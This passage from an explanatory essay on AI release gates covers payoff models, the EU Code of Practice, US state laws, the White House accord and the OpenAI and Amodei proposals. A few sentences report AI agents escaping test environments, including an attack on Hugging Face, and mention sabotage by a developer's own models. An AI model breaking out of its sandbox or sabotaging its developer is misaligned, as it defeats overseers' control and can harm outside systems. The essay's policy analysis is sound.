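A fine above $1 billion is enough to deter early release if the regulator catches every violator, but it has to exceed $2 billion if the regulator catches half of them. The regulator could also order the company to withdraw the model, which would take away the sales that made early release attractive.

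The agreement can hold without a regulator if breaking it is less profitable. For example, a company that releases alone might lose staff and customers, and so earn 2 instead of 4. A then prefers to wait if B waits, but still prefers to release early if B does. If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, waiting earns A an average of 3*q*, while releasing early earns 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Waiting is better when *q* is above one half. In this case, good evidence that B is waiting is enough for A to wait, even if nobody would punish B for releasing early.

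People who trust voluntary standards implicitly assume the second set of profits, while people who want a regulator assume the first. Neither set includes the harm to the public. Two companies could both follow a shared gate and still set it too low, because most of the people who might be hurt are not party to the agreement.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has come closest to giving developers' own gates legal force. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary and does not prove compliance, but a company that doesn't sign must meet the same legal duties another way.

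Measure 4.1 of the code requires a developer to write down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the main systemic risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and there must always be at least one tier that the model has not reached. For hacking, a developer might define one tier for models that can exploit known flaws, a second for models that can find new flaws in weakly protected systems, and a third for models that can find them in well-protected systems. If its model reached the third tier, the developer would have to add a fourth.

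The developer must also justify its tiers and leave a safety margin to allow for the model improving after the assessment, tests missing some of what it can do, and people getting around its safeguards.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then add safeguards and assess it again before proceeding.

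The code specifies the consequence of failure but lets the developer set the threshold. In the ambulance example, this would be like a national rule requiring every service to have and obey a gate on missed emergencies, while each service picks its own percentage and its own medical director declares the result.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory also has to write a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation invalid, and how the signatory made its decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it. This should make it harder to invent a justification later. But the signatory can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

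The code gives some protection to outsiders who test a model already on the market. If they follow the company's rules for disclosing weaknesses, the company generally may not block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. METR had no such protection when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission says it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though its first choice is a technical dialogue with the company.

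For a company with annual turnover of $50 billion, a fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. With the first set of profits above, a fine of that size would deter a developer only if it thought the chance of paying was more than two in three. An order to withdraw the model would probably be a stronger deterrent.

So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). They went to more than 30 providers (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the largest companies had to explain how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on sale.

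On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments, including the July attack on Hugging Face. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said these did not give her an overall view. She had learned of some cases from the press and thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She said investigations were possible but did not announce one.

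The AI Act may not cover these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that the act applies, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market.

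Signatories of the code promise to stop developing a model if they find its risks unacceptable, but the Commission might have trouble enforcing that promise before the model goes on sale. Enforcement after that point would be too late to prevent an accident during training or internal use, which OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly worry about.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American states have mostly required developers to publish their own rules and follow them. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. New York's legislature went further in June 2025 when it passed the RAISE Act, but the state weakened the act considerably before it could take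 effect:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back a dangerous model | Only if the framework says so | Yes, if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Only if the framework says so |
| Report serious safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
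| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Never in this form | 1 January 2027 |

The original New York act contained a release gate written by the state. Its wording was vague, since someone would have had to decide what risk was "unreasonable", but a developer could not have avoided it by rewriting its own policy. The amended act has no such gate, so if a company's framework permits a release, the act gives New York no separate ground to object to the release as too dangerous.

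Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits to the same basic scheme. Audits help because an attorney general who reads a company's framework and its own account of its tests cannot easily tell whether the two match. But an auditor who checks compliance with the framework can do little if its requirements are too weak. Anthropic's annual outside review of its own policy has the same limitation.

The fines are tiny for the industry. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. Even if California caught every violation, one fine would be a thousandth of the amount needed to change the decision in the first payoff table. The laws probably have more effect through publicity. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules could help people who sue it, alarm its shareholders and embarrass its staff, all of which would harm the company more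 than the fine.

### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

A law that punishes developers for breaking their promises gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that helps novices complete more than 20% of the steps in making a weapon, and another promises to release a model only when the risk is "sufficiently minimised". If both release a model that helps novices complete 25% of the steps, the first has clearly broken its promise, but the second can argue that it hasn't.

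In February 2026, according to Fortune, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and its framework seemed to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work on its own for long periods. That may well be true, but OpenAI could not have used this defence if the rule had been explicit.

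In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy that might go beyond what the law required. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and another "for real". He expects companies with less interest in safety to find such documents easy to game.

Anthropic's voluntary policy is separate from the framework it wrote for California under SB 53, so it can make ambitious promises in the policy without risking a fine. The general commitment to pause, which Anthropic removed in February 2026, was in the voluntary policy. SB 53 might not have prevented the change even if the commitment had been in the legal framework. The law lets a company modify its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification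 within 30 days.

On the other hand, if California had treated every safety promise as binding, Anthropic might have deleted the ambitious ones. Readers would have lost the Risk Reports and the roadmap, from which they have learned a great deal. The compliance framework is also broader than the voluntary policy in one respect, because it covers cyberattacks, which SB 53 counts among catastrophic risks. The law therefore seems to have made Anthropic write down a risk that the thresholds in its own policy had left out.

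This case shows that a company can move its more demanding promises to where the law can't enforce them, though one case can't show whether frameworks in general are getting vaguer. The EU's approach addresses this better than larger fines would, because signatories must define measurable tiers and justify them. A regulator can then object to a vague criterion before anyone has broken it. California could require the same of developers without choosing the thresholds itself.

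### The White House accord

The American government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

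Amodei welcomed the accord and noted that it encouraged companies to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic had already promised to do. But InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also argues the public could be in danger if even one company backed out of its voluntary commitments. He is right in the first payoff table, because a company that expects its rival to release early has no reason to wait.

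In the second set of profits, the accord could help by raising *q*, each company's confidence that the others are keeping their promises. Auditors and evaluators would need to be able to check what matters, such as whether a rival has stopped a training run, and be free to report it. Mowshowitz says that companies have given evaluators some access, but less than an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

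### OpenAI's shared thresholds

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved.

The first threshold would concern monitoring, meaning whether a developer can reliably see what its model is doing. A News reports that OpenAI wants to compare models partly by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the correct pieces probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, then

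perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. One that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so a lower figure means a better model.

Perplexity is attractive for a shared gate because developers can calculate it exactly and with little compute, without waiting for a model to finish long tasks. It also tends to fall smoothly as models grow, so a developer could anticipate when a model would reach a threshold. But developers divide text into pieces of different lengths, which changes the figure, so they would need a common unit and a common test text that no model had seen in training. A more basic problem is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, not for predicting text, so it could make a model much better at hacking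 while its perplexity stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and a gate would have to rely mainly on those for models trained this way.

OpenAI's proposal does not say who would give developers permission to cross a threshold, or who would stop one that crossed without it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that the proposal names no government role and no enforcement. OpenAI also accepts that interpreting the standards will require some judgement. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The gate would work only if developers' real incentives resembled the second set of profits.

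### A regulator that could block training

Amodei published his own proposal on the same day, and it does name an enforcer. He wants Congress to require five things:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of a model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could block a release or a training run.
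- Evaluators would work inside each company, much as bank examiners do.
- Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
- An agency could stop a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

In September Amodei also considered a limit on the computing power used for research into more capable models. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing power slows careful and careless companies alike.

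Parekh thinks the second and fifth points together come close to a licence to train. This would go well beyond the state laws and the Commission's likely powers over unreleased models. It would also shift the burden of proof if the agency refused to let a company go ahead until its safeguards were adequate. If training could start unless the agency objected in time, an understaffed agency would let most models through.

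Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process so that officials cannot block models arbitrarily or in secret. His company had good reason to want one after the Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 in June. As that episode shows, officials can already stop a model when they are alarmed enough, but they have no agreed standard for when to do it. This weakens the claim that America has to choose between government gates and none.

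Under his plan, states could set stricter rules than Congress, and a company that complied with the new law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. A developer would therefore have some reason to do better than the regulator's minimum, much as British nuclear operators must keep reducing risk after meeting the limit.

Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that it would constrain developers enough. He points out that the leading developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless an independent body decides what counts as failure. Amodei has not published the capability thresholds, which will be the hardest part of the plan. An agency would face the same measurement problem that Anthropic had with its threshold for automated AI research.

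### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal law required a release gate for AI models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would stop developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, a minimum that is less than 1% of daily revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

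Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The president, who has warned that strict rules could slow America down, would have to sign that bill, or two-thirds of both houses would have to vote to override his veto.

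### The case against government gates

Regulators may not know enough to run a gate well. Developers employ most of the people who understand the newest models, and they pay far more than a government can. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen learned of incidents from the newspapers, which suggests that the problem is real.

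Licensed testers such as METR could supply some of the knowledge regulators lack, and aviation regulators rely on outside specialists too. But the Nimrod Review, which investigated a fatal 2006 RAF crash, found that an independent adviser had signed off safety work without checking it. A government would have to pay the testers, or at least choose them, to keep them from depending on the companies they test.

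A single government gate can also extend one mistake to every developer. If a statute leaves out cyberattacks or sets a threshold too high, every developer can say it has complied with the law, whereas a risk missing from one company's framework may still be covered by another's. Amodei's plan to preserve liability and stricter state laws would reduce this danger, but developers would have to answer to several authorities.

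David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, objects to pre-release approval mainly because of the delay. He calls such approval "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his warning that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve a product. A model might be out of date before an agency finished reviewing it. Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses if the model would have helped doctors or found security flaws before criminals did.

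An AI regulator could speed up approval, however, by clearing a class of small updates in advance, as the FDA does with its change control plans, and reserving long reviews for models that are clearly more capable. Agencies can act within weeks, as California's DMV did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash in San Francisco. A statute could also set a deadline for the agency's decision, but it would have to specify whether a missed deadline meant approval or denial.

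Sacks also suspects that Anthropic wants rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar complaint in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and adds that Amodei has explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. These are fair worries about any licensing system. A law can reduce the burden on smaller companies by applying only to the most capable models, as the state laws roughly do. To constrain officials, it needs to require published criteria, reasons for each decision and a right of appeal, safeguards that outsiders don't have when a company makes the decision.

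Karpf is also suspicious of Amodei's motives but draws the opposite conclusion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks competition between lightly regulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Since Anthropic is winning that competition, he doesn't want its chief executive to decide how fast everyone should go. If companies can't be trusted to write the law, there is little reason to trust them to enforce their own policies without one.

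The hardest objection is that an American gate does not bind foreign rivals, such as Chinese developers. If both American developers in the first payoff table waited and a foreign company took $2.5 billion from each, they would earn only $0.5 billion each, less than the $1 billion each earns when both release early. A large enough fine could still make them wait, but both would have good reason to lobby against the gate, and the foreign model might be no safer than theirs.

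Amodei puts America's lead over China at six to twelve months. If American developers waited the full 90 days for each new model and Chinese developers never waited, a six-month lead would last for two models and a twelve-month lead for four. This is probably too pessimistic, because American researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait, and Chinese companies, which learn partly by copying American models, would slow down somewhat too. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports and on copying to preserve the lead, which would give American developers more time to be careful.

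A national gate can delay the spread of a capability only for a limited time if countries that are behind in AI keep developing their own models. Like a pause by a single company, it works better against sabotage by the developer's own models than against terrorists, who could download a similar foreign model six months later. The delay would still help if governments used it to prepare. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The agreement does not commit either country to hold back a model, but each would need a source of information like this to believe that the other was waiting.
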